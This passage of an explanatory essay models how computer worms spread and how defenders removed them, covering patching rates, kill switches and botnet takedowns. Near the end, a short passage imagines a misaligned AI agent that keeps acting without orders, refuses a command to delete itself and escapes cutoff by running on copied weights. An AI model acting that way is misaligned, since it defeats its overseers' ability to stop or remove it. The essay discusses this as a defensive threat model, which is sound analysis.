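*β*(*t*) = *β*₀ (1 − *I/N*)^*η*

In the first line, vulnerable machines either catch the worm or receive protection. The second removes infected machines at a constant rate, as in the basic model. In the third, people protect healthy machines faster as more machines have been infected, because infections make them aware of the worm. The last line lowers the infection rate as the network fills with copies, and *η* sets the strength of this effect.

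With values that Zou and colleagues chose to fit the data, the model reproduces the evening decline and estimates that about 60% of vulnerable machines online were infected at 19:00. The good fit can't establish how much of the slowdown came from congestion and how much from people's actions. The evidence for congestion is also indirect, since it comes from a router manufacturer's report that the worm's traffic had made some of its devices run out of memory and restart.

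Since protection responds to visible infections, most of it arrives after the worm has spread widely. With *η* = 3, the value in the fitted model, congestion slows each copy to about a third of its original rate of spread when 30% of machines are infected. If operators then clean most of those machines without patching them, the congestion clears and the copies they missed spread almost three times as fast.

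The fitted values also imply a reproduction number of 16 at the start, when *β*₀*N* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.05. Each copy then makes 16 successors, and the critical coverage for a perfect patch is about 94%. On that estimate, a copy still made about 11 successors when 32% of machines had the patch, and nearly 6 when 64% had it. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be more than ten times too high for the patching done by August 1 to have been enough.

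### Blocking the worm in the network

If people patch too slowly, defenders might instead block the worm's traffic between machines. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two ways to do this. In address blocking, defenders list the infected machines, and other machines ignore traffic from them. In content filtering, network equipment drops any message that contains the worm's code. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten connection attempts a second from each copy. The team called a defence fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of runs.

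They first assumed that every machine took part. Address blocking then worked if each infected machine was added to the list within 20 minutes, a limit that follows from the basic model. The Internet's older address system has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a copy that tries ten a second finds one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines about every 20 minutes. Blocking it sooner keeps *R*₀ below 1.

Content filtering allowed about two hours to respond, because a single description of the worm blocks every copy, including those nobody has found. Until filtering starts, the worm spreads freely, and at this rate it multiplies about twentyfold an hour while targets are plentiful. After four hours, it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines in the average run, and at most 80% in 95 out of 100 runs.

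Faster worms leave much less time to react. To keep infections to 10% when a worm makes 100 attempts a second, address blocking had to start within three minutes, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes.

The team then dropped the assumption that everyone took part, and used a map of the Internet's routes on the day of the outbreak. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edge of 75% of customer networks still let the original worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected Internet providers kept it below 5%. The hub effect helped the defence here, because most traffic passes through a few large providers.

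Filters at the 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. Even so, Moore and colleagues found that a fast worm, making 100 infection attempts a second, could reach 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly the filters started.

Two features of the simulation explain why such a small gap could matter so much. Coverage of the routes between individual machines was slightly lower, at 98.9%, partly because traffic inside a single network never crosses a provider's filter. And nobody repaired any machines during the 24 hours, which the team considered the minimum time specialists would need to develop and distribute a treatment. An unfiltered copy finds a target about every two minutes. If the filter stops 98.9% of its attempts, and the gaps are scattered evenly, the copy still finds one about every three hours. At that rate, one copy becomes nearly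 3,000 in a day. Until machines are repaired, a filter can only slow the worm, and it has to slow it enough for the repairs to arrive in time.

### How quickly people patch

Moore and colleagues report that half of the machines infected by Code Red had the patch sixteen days after the outbreak, and that thousands still lacked it after six weeks. The owners had a strong reason to install it, since the worm had already infected their machines.

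Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed patching before a worm arrived as well as after. In July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt connections, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over the server. Rescorla tested 891 vulnerable or potentially vulnerable servers several times a day. One week after the announcement, administrators had fixed 23% of them, and after two weeks still less than a third. The vulnerable percentage in the first month closely followed the curve

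*V* = 60 + 36 *e*^(−0.11*t*)

where *t* is in days. The second term halves about every six days, so the people who were going to patch did so quickly. The 60 is the share that the curve never gets below, and it was almost exactly the share still vulnerable when the Slapper worm began to exploit the flaw in mid-September.

Slapper prompted a second round of patching, which Rescorla projected would level off with about 32% of servers still vulnerable. (The published decay constant for this round, 0.008 a day, is probably a misprint for 0.08, which would mean a half-life of about nine days.) He concluded that administrators fell into three roughly equal groups: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who wait until somebody exploits it, and those who do nothing.

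The effort required to fix the hole doesn't seem to explain the delay. Administrators could have closed it by switching off an obsolete feature in a settings file, but no more than ten servers showed signs of this at any time. Most of the vendors' announcements did not mention the option. Who ran the server mattered more. After 27 days, 71% of servers on the smallest networks were still vulnerable, compared with 15% of those at the large hosting company Verio. Another hosting company, Alabanza, fixed nothing until Slapper appeared and then fixed everything, so one decision at such a company can change whether a whole cluster of machines is vulnerable.

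Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the same library, received far more publicity. It let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. The hundred most popular sites all had the fix within 48 hours. Across the million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days and 3.1% after eight weeks, so between 87% and 94% of the initially vulnerable sites had patched by then.

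Progress was slower on the Internet as a whole, where the vulnerable share of encrypted web servers fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same period. Kudelski Security's *heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) recorded the start of the slowdown in scans of the whole Internet on four consecutive days in April. The number of vulnerable servers fell by about 164,000 between the first two scans but by only 36,000 between the last two, over a weekend. On June 21 Errata Security (2014), a security blog, still counted about 300,000. Scanners differ in what they detect, so these totals are not directly comparable.

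A few companies accounted for much of the Heartbleed problem too. In the first scan by Durumeric and colleagues, ten networks held 57% of the vulnerable servers but only 8.6% of all encrypted servers. When several of these networks patched, mostly within a single day in late April, the vulnerable share for the entire Internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6%. The team also wrote to operators whose servers were still vulnerable after three weeks. Those who received the message patched 47% more often than those who had not yet been told, so some of the remaining operators would act if someone reached them.

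The newest large data set comes from the security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records for its 2026 report on data breaches. The records cover flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to have been used by attackers, and each instance is one flaw on one system. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that in 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and that about 9% remained open with no prospect of closure soon. Organisations closed more instances than ever, but the total had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

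Verizon's figures for whole organisations look worse. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations found that they had fully repaired only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Both sets of figures can be right, because an organisation that repairs 99 of its 100 affected machines has fixed nearly all instances of the flaw but has not fully repaired it.

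| Source | What was measured | Time until half were fixed | Share left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 359,000 machines infected by Code Red | 16 days from the outbreak | 36% in August 2001 |
| Rescorla | 891 OpenSSL servers | About 7 weeks, and only after a worm appeared | About 32%, projected |
| Durumeric and colleagues | Servers vulnerable two days after the Heartbleed announcement | 14 days from the first scan | 32% after eight weeks |
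| Abbasi | 527 million instances of known exploited flaws | About 16 days from listing, estimated | 9% |

The half-lives are surprisingly similar, given how much the software industry changed between 2001 and 2025. The smaller tail in the last row may reflect better patching, but the rows cover different populations. Qualys's records presumably come from organisations that already scan for flaws, and not from the home users and forgotten office computers that spread Code Red. Qualys also sells automated repair, so its conclusion that manual patching has reached its limit deserves more caution than its counts.

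### One patching curve worked through

Suppose that a worm uses a flaw whose patch spreads like the average in the 2025 records. Abbasi notes that organisations had closed 12.1% of instances before CISA listed the flaw, so about 88% were open on the day of listing. A curve through that point, the 35% at day 28 and the 9% tail is

open share = 9% + 79% × *e*^(−*t*/25)

If each instance counts as a separate host and the patch works perfectly, the critical coverage for a worm with *R*₀ = 5 is 80%, and the patching curve reaches that level after about 49 days.

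Suppose the worm starts on the day of listing with 100 copies among a million hosts, and would double daily if no host had the patch. Unchecked, it would infect all million hosts in about two weeks. Patching slows it by protecting new targets and removing copies from infected hosts. In the basic model with this patching curve added, the number of infected hosts peaks at about 110,000 after four weeks. It then falls, but about 45,000 hosts still carry the worm when coverage reaches 80%. If the worm started with a single copy, the peak would be about 6,000.

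So patching at its usual pace limits a worm that doubles daily, and does so far more when the outbreak starts small. It has almost no effect on a worm that doubles every hour. Such a worm would infect most of the vulnerable hosts within a day, while patching would reduce the share of vulnerable hosts by about three percentage points.

Measuring patching time from the listing date also makes defenders look faster than they are. CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have begun to use it, so a worm could have a head start of days or weeks.

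For some worms, patching never reaches the critical coverage. If 9% of hosts stay permanently open, a worm can persist if its *R*₀ is above about 11. Fast-copying worms can easily reach such values. A copy that finds a new host every 20 minutes, as in the quarantine simulations, and survives for a day makes 72 successors while hosts are plentiful. The level of patching on the OpenSSL servers would not have stopped even the slower worm, with *R*₀ = 5, because a third of the servers were unpatched and each copy would still have made about 1.6 successors.

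### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry attacked Windows computers on May 12, 2017, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. It spread by itself through a flaw in the way Windows shares files. Microsoft had released a patch on March 14, 59 days earlier. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers had published working code for exploiting the flaw. The worm still hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments and turn away ambulances.

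On the 2025 patching curve, about 17% of hosts would still be vulnerable after 59 days, enough to sustain any worm with *R*₀ above 6. The comparison with WannaCry is only a guide, because nobody measured patching of its flaw as carefully as Moore and colleagues did for Code Red's. But it does show that a fast worldwide outbreak can happen two months after a patch is released without anything unusual going wrong.

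The registration of a web address, rather than patching, ended the first wave. Each new copy of WannaCry began by trying to contact a long, meaningless web address, and quit if it received an answer. The author may have meant this check to detect researchers' test networks, which often answer every request. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it that same afternoon to track infections. From then on, new copies that could reach the address shut down before they encrypted or infected anything.

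The registration took effect worldwide within hours, faster than any patching campaign could have. It worked even on machines that no defender knew about, because every copy made the same check. But it did not make any machine immune. Computers that could not reach the address, for instance because their company's network blocked direct connections to the web, stayed at risk. The protection also lasted only as long as the address stayed online, and attackers soon tried to take it down. Within days, other people had released altered versions that checked different addresses or none at all.

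The patch still protected computers that had it from the worm's automatic spread, and the first wave would probably have been larger without those two months of patching. The kill switch also gave everyone else time to install the patch, and Microsoft took the unusual step of issuing patches for Windows XP and other versions it had stopped supporting. Not everyone used that time, and in August 2018, fifteen months later, a WannaCry variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a new machine to the network without first scanning it for viruses.

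## Conficker and PlugX, two worms that outlived their operators

Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008, contacted web addresses as WannaCry did, but it did so to collect instructions. Defenders took over those addresses and cut the worm off from its author. Its copies still went on infecting other machines for years after the author had abandoned them.

### How Conficker spread and took orders

Conficker used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on October 23, 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then a second version could also spread through USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords. Neither route needed the flaw, so the patch alone no longer protected a machine.

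The worm was also hard to remove. It switched off Windows updates and common antivirus programs. People who saved their files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer put the worm back when they plugged the drive in. CAIDA, an Internet research group, noted that copies searched the networks around machines they had infected, as well as random addresses, so a cleaned machine could soon face another attack. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines caught the worm again after a restart, and wrote a tool to immunise machines against it.

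Before Conficker, botnets usually received commands through a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker computed a new list of 250 names every day, and each copy tried to contact them. Its author could reach the botnet by registering any one of these names, so defenders had to take all 250 to prevent this. But every copy produced the same list, so once researchers worked out the method, they could compute the names in advance.

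### The contest over domain names

The security firm FireEye had recently tried this defence against Srizbi, a spam botnet. For about two weeks it registered the domains Srizbi would use next, but then the money ran out and the criminals regained control. The Conficker Working Group, which formed in early 2009, avoided that problem by bringing in the organisations that run the domain name system. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees, and the companies that manage endings such as .com and .org helped register the names. When the group announced itself on February 12, it had already registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

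Within weeks the author released a new version, Conficker C. From April 1, it would compute 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most belonging to individual countries, and each machine would try 500 of the names. Blocking even 99% of them would have achieved very little. If the author had registered the remaining 500, each machine would have tried five working names a day on average, and more than 99% of machines would have reached at least one.

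The group persuaded most of the country registries to help, and on April 1 it blocked every name. But in March it had accidentally left two of the older version's domains unregistered, which let the author upgrade nearly a million machines to C. Those machines could also pass updates directly to one another, without a domain. A week after April 1, the author used this route to install spam software and a fake antivirus program. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that close to a million people bought the fake program, for $50 to $100 each. This installation was the author's last known use of the botnet.

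Members of the group saw keeping the author from controlling the botnet as their biggest success, and failing to clean the infected machines as their biggest failure. A year after the outbreak began, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the earlier versions, and the number had levelled off. Conficker C had fallen from more than a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. One likely reason is that the earlier versions could replace removed copies by infecting new machines, while C could not. The fake antivirus program may also have alerted some of C's victims to the infection.

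### Six years of sinkhole records

The Working Group pointed the captured domains at its own servers (sinkholes), which logged every machine that contacted them. Asghari and colleagues used the logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure the worm's decline in 62 countries. The data are unusually good for studying clean-up because the attackers lost control early and were no longer trying to rebuild the botnet.

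Counting infected machines was difficult because many Internet providers regularly change their customers' addresses. In Germany an address typically changed every day, so one infected computer could appear as seven in a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses that appeared in each country in an average hour and divided that count by the country's number of broadband subscribers. The hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but it allows a fairer comparison between countries.

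They fitted a curve in two parts to each country. Until the peak, at time *t*ₚ, the number of infected machines follows a logistic curve like Code Red's:

*bots*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

After the peak, it shrinks by a constant percentage each week:

*bots*(*t*) = *H e*^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ))

Here *K* is the level at which growth would stop, *r* is the growth rate, *t*₀ is the midpoint of the growth phase, *H* is the height of the peak and *γ* is the rate of decline. The curves fitted the data closely in every country. Standard epidemic models fitted less well in almost every country. The simplest of these models also does not allow for reinfection, which had been a major problem for some companies.

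Conficker infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. They then fell at a median rate of 0.009 a week, or 37% a year. At that rate, the number of infected machines halves in about 18 months and takes nearly ten years to fall by 99%. Infections fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines worldwide still carried the worm.

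These figures are removals minus new infections, so they don't show how quickly people cleaned each machine. If the worm had stopped spreading, a decline of 0.009 a week would mean the average machine stayed infected for about two years. But the total would fall just as slowly if, on average, owners cleaned their machines after ten weeks and each infection led to 0.91 others. Both slow cleaning and reinfection probably played a part. Two North American Internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while other customers' machines were reinfected soon after cleaning.

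Countries differed much more in the height of the peak, which ranged from about 0.01% of broadband subscribers to more than 1%. After adjusting for the use of vulnerable versions of Windows, Asghari and colleagues found that software piracy and the general level of computer development explained 78% of the variation. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy, other things being equal. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable it.

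Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to get infected machines cleaned. A centre typically gathered data on infections, worked with Internet providers to warn customers, and offered them help with removal. The study found that the centres had no visible effect on Conficker's growth, peak or decline. Poor targeting alone does not explain this result, because most infected machines were on the networks of consumer Internet providers, which the centres targeted.

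This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The comparison included so few countries with centres that it could have missed a modest benefit, and staff at the German centre said much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because the sinkholes had made it look harmless, in which case containing the worm made them less willing to remove it.

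In many countries, Conficker declined even more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. Its victims were apparently less likely than other people to upgrade their computers. Dark Reading's *Conficker* reports that later detections by the security company Trend Micro held steady for several years at more than 20,000 a month.

Industrial sites are an extreme case. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) examines a Conficker infection at Germany's Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in 2016. Carhart and Hoff's *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026) describes old malware that has persisted unnoticed in industrial networks for years, sometimes decades. Carhart's blog post *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that finding between 10 and 70 different worms at once is not uncommon.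 Many of the affected computers are too old to run modern security software and too important to switch off.

### A $7 takeover

PlugX is a remote-control program that hackers linked to China have used since at least 2008. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda built a variant that spreads through USB drives. When a user clicks on what looks like the drive's contents, the worm installs itself on the computer and opens a hidden folder with the real files, so nothing seems wrong. The computer then infects other drives plugged into it. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes outbreaks in places as far apart as Papua New Guinea and Ghana.

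Every copy of this variant reported to the same IP address. By September 2023 the server there no longer responded, and the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that the sinkhole Sekoia put there received about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day. The daily figure is the better guide to the worm's size because the total counts computers again when their addresses change, as it did for Conficker, though the daily figure misses computers that are rarely online.

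Sekoia could also send commands to the copies. Conficker's author had used encryption to stop anyone who registered a domain from hijacking the botnet, so the Working Group could not command the copies to delete themselves. PlugX's protection was much weaker, because part of its encryption key was in the worm's code and the server supplied the rest. Whoever held the server's address could therefore command the copies, and one of the built-in commands made the worm delete itself.

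### Two ways to delete the worm

Aimé and Meslay proposed two methods. The simpler one used that built-in command. A single reply from the server, identical for every computer, removed the worm from the computer but left any infected drive as it was. (Police had already removed the Emotet botnet through its own servers in 2021, using an uninstaller.)

For the other method, they wrote a cleaning program that the server could install with six replies. It removed the worm from the computer and from an infected drive that was plugged in at the time, and moved the user's files back to their normal place. But this meant running new code on a stranger's computer, rearranging the files on the drive and deleting the data the worm had collected there. The program also did not stay on the computer, so it could not clean drives plugged in later. A permanent version could have, but it would have left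 the authorities' own software on people's machines.

Deleting even malicious software from other people's computers without permission is legally risky. Sekoia therefore left the decision to each country's authorities, an arrangement it called "sovereign disinfection", and built a website where officials could choose which networks to treat. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 expressed interest in deletion and ten went ahead. The Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie supervised the operation, which mainly used the simpler method because it was less intrusive.

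The French-led operation began on July 18, 2024. By late December, the server had sent 59,475 deletion messages to 5,539 addresses, far fewer than the 90,000 or more that had been reporting every day. The Hacker News' *PlugX Malware* (2024) quotes Sekoia's explanation that the participating countries were not the most infected ones and that some had selected only certain networks.

The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* describes how the US part of the operation worked. A federal rule lets a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers if they are in five or more judicial districts. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its IP address and sent the delete command only if the computer was in the United States. The command stopped the worm, deleted its files and removed the settings that restarted it. The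 FBI had tested the command to check that it left legitimate files alone.

The FBI delayed telling the computers' owners because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the worm. It later notified the owners through their Internet providers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation had deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks by January 3, 2025, when the last of nine 14-day warrants expired. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, though some computers probably appeared under more than one address.

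### Why the command misses drives and offline machines

The server can send the delete command only in reply to a computer that contacts it, so it can't reach computers on isolated networks. A USB drive can't contact the server by itself, so a copy on one can survive for years and then infect a computer. Even a cleaned computer can be reinfected this way, because deletion doesn't immunise it. The drives can therefore reseed the population, like the outside arrivals in the earlier model. Paganini (2024) reports in *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* that Sekoia concluded no single command to the infected computers could remove the worm completely.

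The FBI's experience fits this. Nearly four months after the first warrant, it still reported a "consistent rate of disinfection". If the same computers had been contacting the server every day, the FBI would have reached most of them under the first warrant, and the daily numbers would have dropped. The steady rate suggests that other infected computers kept appearing, either because they had been offline or because drives had newly infected them. In the French-led operation, the server sent nearly eleven deletion messages per address. Some may have gone to reinfected computers, although several computers can also share one address.

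How long the server keeps deleting copies also matters. Suppose an infected computer passes the worm to four drives a year, and each drive infects half a computer on average before somebody wipes it or throws it away. Each infected computer then leads to two more. If the server deletes the worm from every online computer within a day of infection, each one infects only about 0.01 drives, and the worm almost stops spreading among them. The worm still spreads as before on isolated networks.

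This protection ends when the server stops sending the command. After the last US warrant expired, a computer that caught the worm from an old drive would no longer have been cleaned under it. To eliminate the worm from online computers, the server would have to keep sending the command for as long as infected drives remained in use.

### Copying without anyone in control

Conficker and PlugX could copy themselves without orders, but their operators needed a working command channel to direct them. Taking over that channel made the worms much less dangerous without stopping their spread. The Conficker Working Group never came close to removing the worm, but it prevented the author from using millions of infected computers for fraud or attacks on other systems. Defenders can therefore prevent much of the harm from a worm that depends on orders, even if most of its copies remain in place.

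This protection needs continual work. The Working Group had no agreed end date, and while it was still blocking tens of thousands of domains a day, some country registries said they would stop helping with Conficker C. With PlugX, Sekoia bought the abandoned address first, but a criminal could have bought it just as cheaply. Sekoia warned, according to SecurityWeek, that anyone who owned the server or could intercept its traffic could send arbitrary commands to the infected computers.

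An abandoned worm can also do some harm by itself. Conficker left computers without updates or antivirus protection, which exposed them to other malware. In late 2014, Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs over six weeks. The overlap was 6% when they compared the lists day by day, which is still high given that each infection affected only a small share of Internet users. PlugX was designed to copy certain files onto USB drives automatically, whether or not anybody was there to collect them.

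Other malware has carried its whole objective in its code. Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread through USB drives and local networks. *ICSLure* (2025) notes that it could operate without contacting a command server, so taking over such a server would not have stopped the sabotage. But Stuxnet's makers had given it a very narrow target, and it did little damage to most computers it infected.

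A misaligned AI agent could act as independently as Stuxnet and take a much wider range of actions. If it already has a goal, it can choose its next step without orders. Each surviving copy could then do harm even after defenders cut off an operator, so they would still need to remove the copies.

Such an agent might also adapt. Conficker changed only when its author released a new version. PlugX copies from 2020 still contacted the same address in 2024 and ran commands from whoever controlled it, which is why Sekoia's command worked. An agent might instead find another server or refuse a command to delete itself. The company that runs its model could still cut off its access, unless the agent was already running on copied weights elsewhere.

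## How Emotet and TrickBot came back after takedowns

Emotet and TrickBot were working criminal businesses, and the people behind them rebuilt after each takedown. Microsoft and its partners disabled 94% of TrickBot's known servers in October 2020. Three months later, police took over Emotet's network and made the malware delete itself. By November 2021 both botnets were infecting computers again. By contrast, Conficker's author gave up the botnet within months of losing its domain names, and nobody was running the PlugX server when Sekoia bought its address.

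### How Emotet found new machines

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and grew into a service that sold access to infected computers. Its customers used that access to install their own malware, including TrickBot and the Ryuk ransomware. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), several hundred servers around the world managed the infected computers, spread Emotet to new ones and served the customers.

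Most victims caught Emotet from an email with a Word document attached. If the reader enabled macros, which are small programs inside a document, the macro installed the malware. Infected machines then helped produce the next round of emails. Emotet collected messages and contacts from each victim, and its operators used them to send malicious replies within existing conversations, according to WeLiveSecurity (2023), the blog of the security company ESET. Emotet could also spread from one machine to the next inside an office network.

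Emotet spread partly by copying itself, but it depended on its operators to write the emails, decide when to send them and keep the servers running. The operators sometimes paused for months, as in the summer of 2019.

### The seizure and the uninstaller

In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ukrainian police arrested two people who had deployed and managed the servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected at some point since April 2020.

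The police then used Emotet's own update system. They replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, and infected machines downloaded it at their next scheduled update. The file cut each machine off from the operators and connected it to police servers. It did not remove any other malware that Emotet's customers had installed.

The file also contained an uninstaller, set to run after April 25, 2021. Hasherezade and Segura, of the security company Malwarebytes, thought the three-month wait might give administrators time to check for other infections. They also showed that a computer newly infected by a malicious document would download the police file and report to the police server, so the takedown dealt with some later infections as well as existing ones.

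Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many machines the uninstaller cleaned. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number due for removal at roughly one million. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes a police figure of more than 50,000 systems redirected to police servers. The 1.6 million figure counts infections over nine months, so it is probably well above the number active on any one day. Segura also told Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices* that some machines may have received the file without running the uninstaller, for example if an antivirus program had quarantined it.

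The old botnet did not recover. In *Emotet Returns*, Duncan (2021) saw leftover emails for a few weeks after the seizure, then no new Emotet until November. G DATA (2021), a German security company, concluded that the takedown had apparently destroyed Emotet's own botnet permanently.

### The return through TrickBot

On the evening of November 14, 2021, 291 days after the police announcement, computers infected with TrickBot tried to download an unfamiliar file. cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021) identified the file as a new version of Emotet, compiled about 35 minutes earlier. It hid its code in the same style as the old version but used different encryption. Emotet's spam resumed the next day.

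The new Emotet botnet grew from computers that TrickBot had already infected, not from machines that the uninstaller had missed. Emotet's operators still had their code, and TrickBot installed it for them, just as Emotet had delivered TrickBot to its own victims for years. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites research by the security company AdvIntel that credits much of the return to Conti, a ransomware gang that had relied on Emotet to get into its victims' networks and wanted it back.

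Boyarchuk and colleagues observed nine waves of Emotet attacks on one security company's customers in the first half of 2022. By March, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries (*What Global Network Visibility Reveals*, 2022). That is very roughly 1,100 a day since Emotet's return, compared with 5,500 a day in the nine months before the takedown. The two counts used different methods, but the new botnet was clearly still much smaller. It probably kept growing, since the title of a September AdvIntel report, listed in the malware research catalogue Malpedia, gives a figure of over a million compromised machines through 2022.

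### Why the number of infected machines was the wrong measure

The critical coverage in the basic model applies to copies that replace themselves. Machines that people infect are more like the copies that arrive from outside. If the operators add *s* machines a day and each stays infected for an average of *T* days, the number of infected machines settles at *sT*, even if no machine infects another. If a takedown removes a share *c* of them and the operators keep adding machines at the same rate, the number returns to nine-tenths of its old level after *T* ln(10*c*) days.

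With *T* = 30, recovery takes 66 days if the takedown removes 90% of the machines and 69 days if it removes all of them. Removing the last 10% therefore delays recovery by three days, whereas it would have ended a population that only copied itself. A takedown has a larger effect if it stops the operators from working for a while or permanently lowers *s*.

Emotet combined both kinds of growth, so neither model fits it exactly. But a botnet can return after its infected machines are gone if people keep infecting new ones. The important things left after the takedown were the operators who were still free, their code, and their partners in other gangs. Police had arrested two people, and nobody outside the group knew how much of its skills and contacts those arrests had removed.

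Emotet later declined after Microsoft made a change that lowered *s*. In July 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office documents from the Internet, having withdrawn a first attempt that spring because users complained. WeLiveSecurity reports that infections then dropped significantly, with no notable activity for the rest of the summer. The operators tried other file types but struggled to find one that worked as well. They ran three small campaigns in March 2023, two of which still used the blocked macros, and the botnet then became inactive.

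ESET's researchers thought Emotet had most likely gone quiet because it lacked an effective route into hosts, but they could not rule out a holiday or a change of owner. If the macro change was the main cause, closing one route did more lasting damage than removing Emotet from as many as a million hosts. In 2024, SC Magazine's *More info on Emotet leader sought by international operation* reported that police were still looking for Emotet's leader, known as "Odd".

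### TrickBot and its replacement servers

TrickBot also drew on malware targeted in an earlier takedown. In November 2015, Moscow police made arrests and seizures aimed at the operators of the banking trojan Dyre. Development of TrickBot began in 2016, and Malwarebytes' *TrickBot takes down server infrastructure after months of inactivity* (2022) notes that Dyre inspired many of its original features.

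Microsoft obtained a court order against TrickBot in October 2020 because it feared ransomware attacks on the US election on November 3. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) gives the results up to October 18. Microsoft and its partners had found 69 core servers and disabled 62. The other seven were infected household or office devices, such as routers, that TrickBot used as servers. The operators tried to add 59 new servers, and the defenders disabled 58 of them, bringing the total to 120 of 128 servers disabled.

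The operators were adding nearly ten servers a day, so the defenders' speed mattered more than the 94% total. Microsoft reports it could find and disable a new server in less than three hours. If every new server had lasted three hours, only one or two would have been working at any moment, apart from the devices and any servers Microsoft had not found. Microsoft saw signs that the operators were spending their time rebuilding instead of launching new attacks, and that they were trying to use a rival gang to deliver their malware.

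The security company Intel 471 doubted at the time that this would be enough. It judged that even if defenders cleaned every infected computer at once, TrickBot's operators would have little trouble infecting new ones. Intel 471's *Something strange is going on with Trickbot* (2022) reports TrickBot campaigns throughout 2021, despite the server seizures and several arrests. One year after the operation, TrickBot had enough infected machines to restart Emotet.

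TrickBot's own operators shut it down on February 24, 2022, after two months without a new campaign. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022) gives two reasons. Security products had become good at detecting the ageing malware, which made every protected computer harder to infect. Conti had also been recruiting from the gang, which left the botnet without some of its staff, though those people kept working in cybercrime.

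### Two botnets with opposite outcomes

The survival of other botnets also depended heavily on their operators. In March 2012, security companies and volunteers took over Kelihos.B, a spam botnet of roughly 110,000 machines, by feeding false contacts to its peer-to-peer network. The operators had a new version running in under a day. Kelihos went on sending spam until 2017, when Spanish police arrested the man who ran it, Pyotr Levashov, and the FBI took over what remained.

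Gameover Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole bank logins, fared much worse than Kelihos.B. In mid-2014 the FBI and its partners disrupted the links between infected machines, seized the botnet's servers and took control of the backup domain names, all within a few days. Six weeks later, US prosecutors reported that nearly all active infected machines were contacting the government's server instead of the criminals', although the number of infections had fallen by only 31%. A new version appeared that July, but it stayed far smaller. The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, was still free in Russia.

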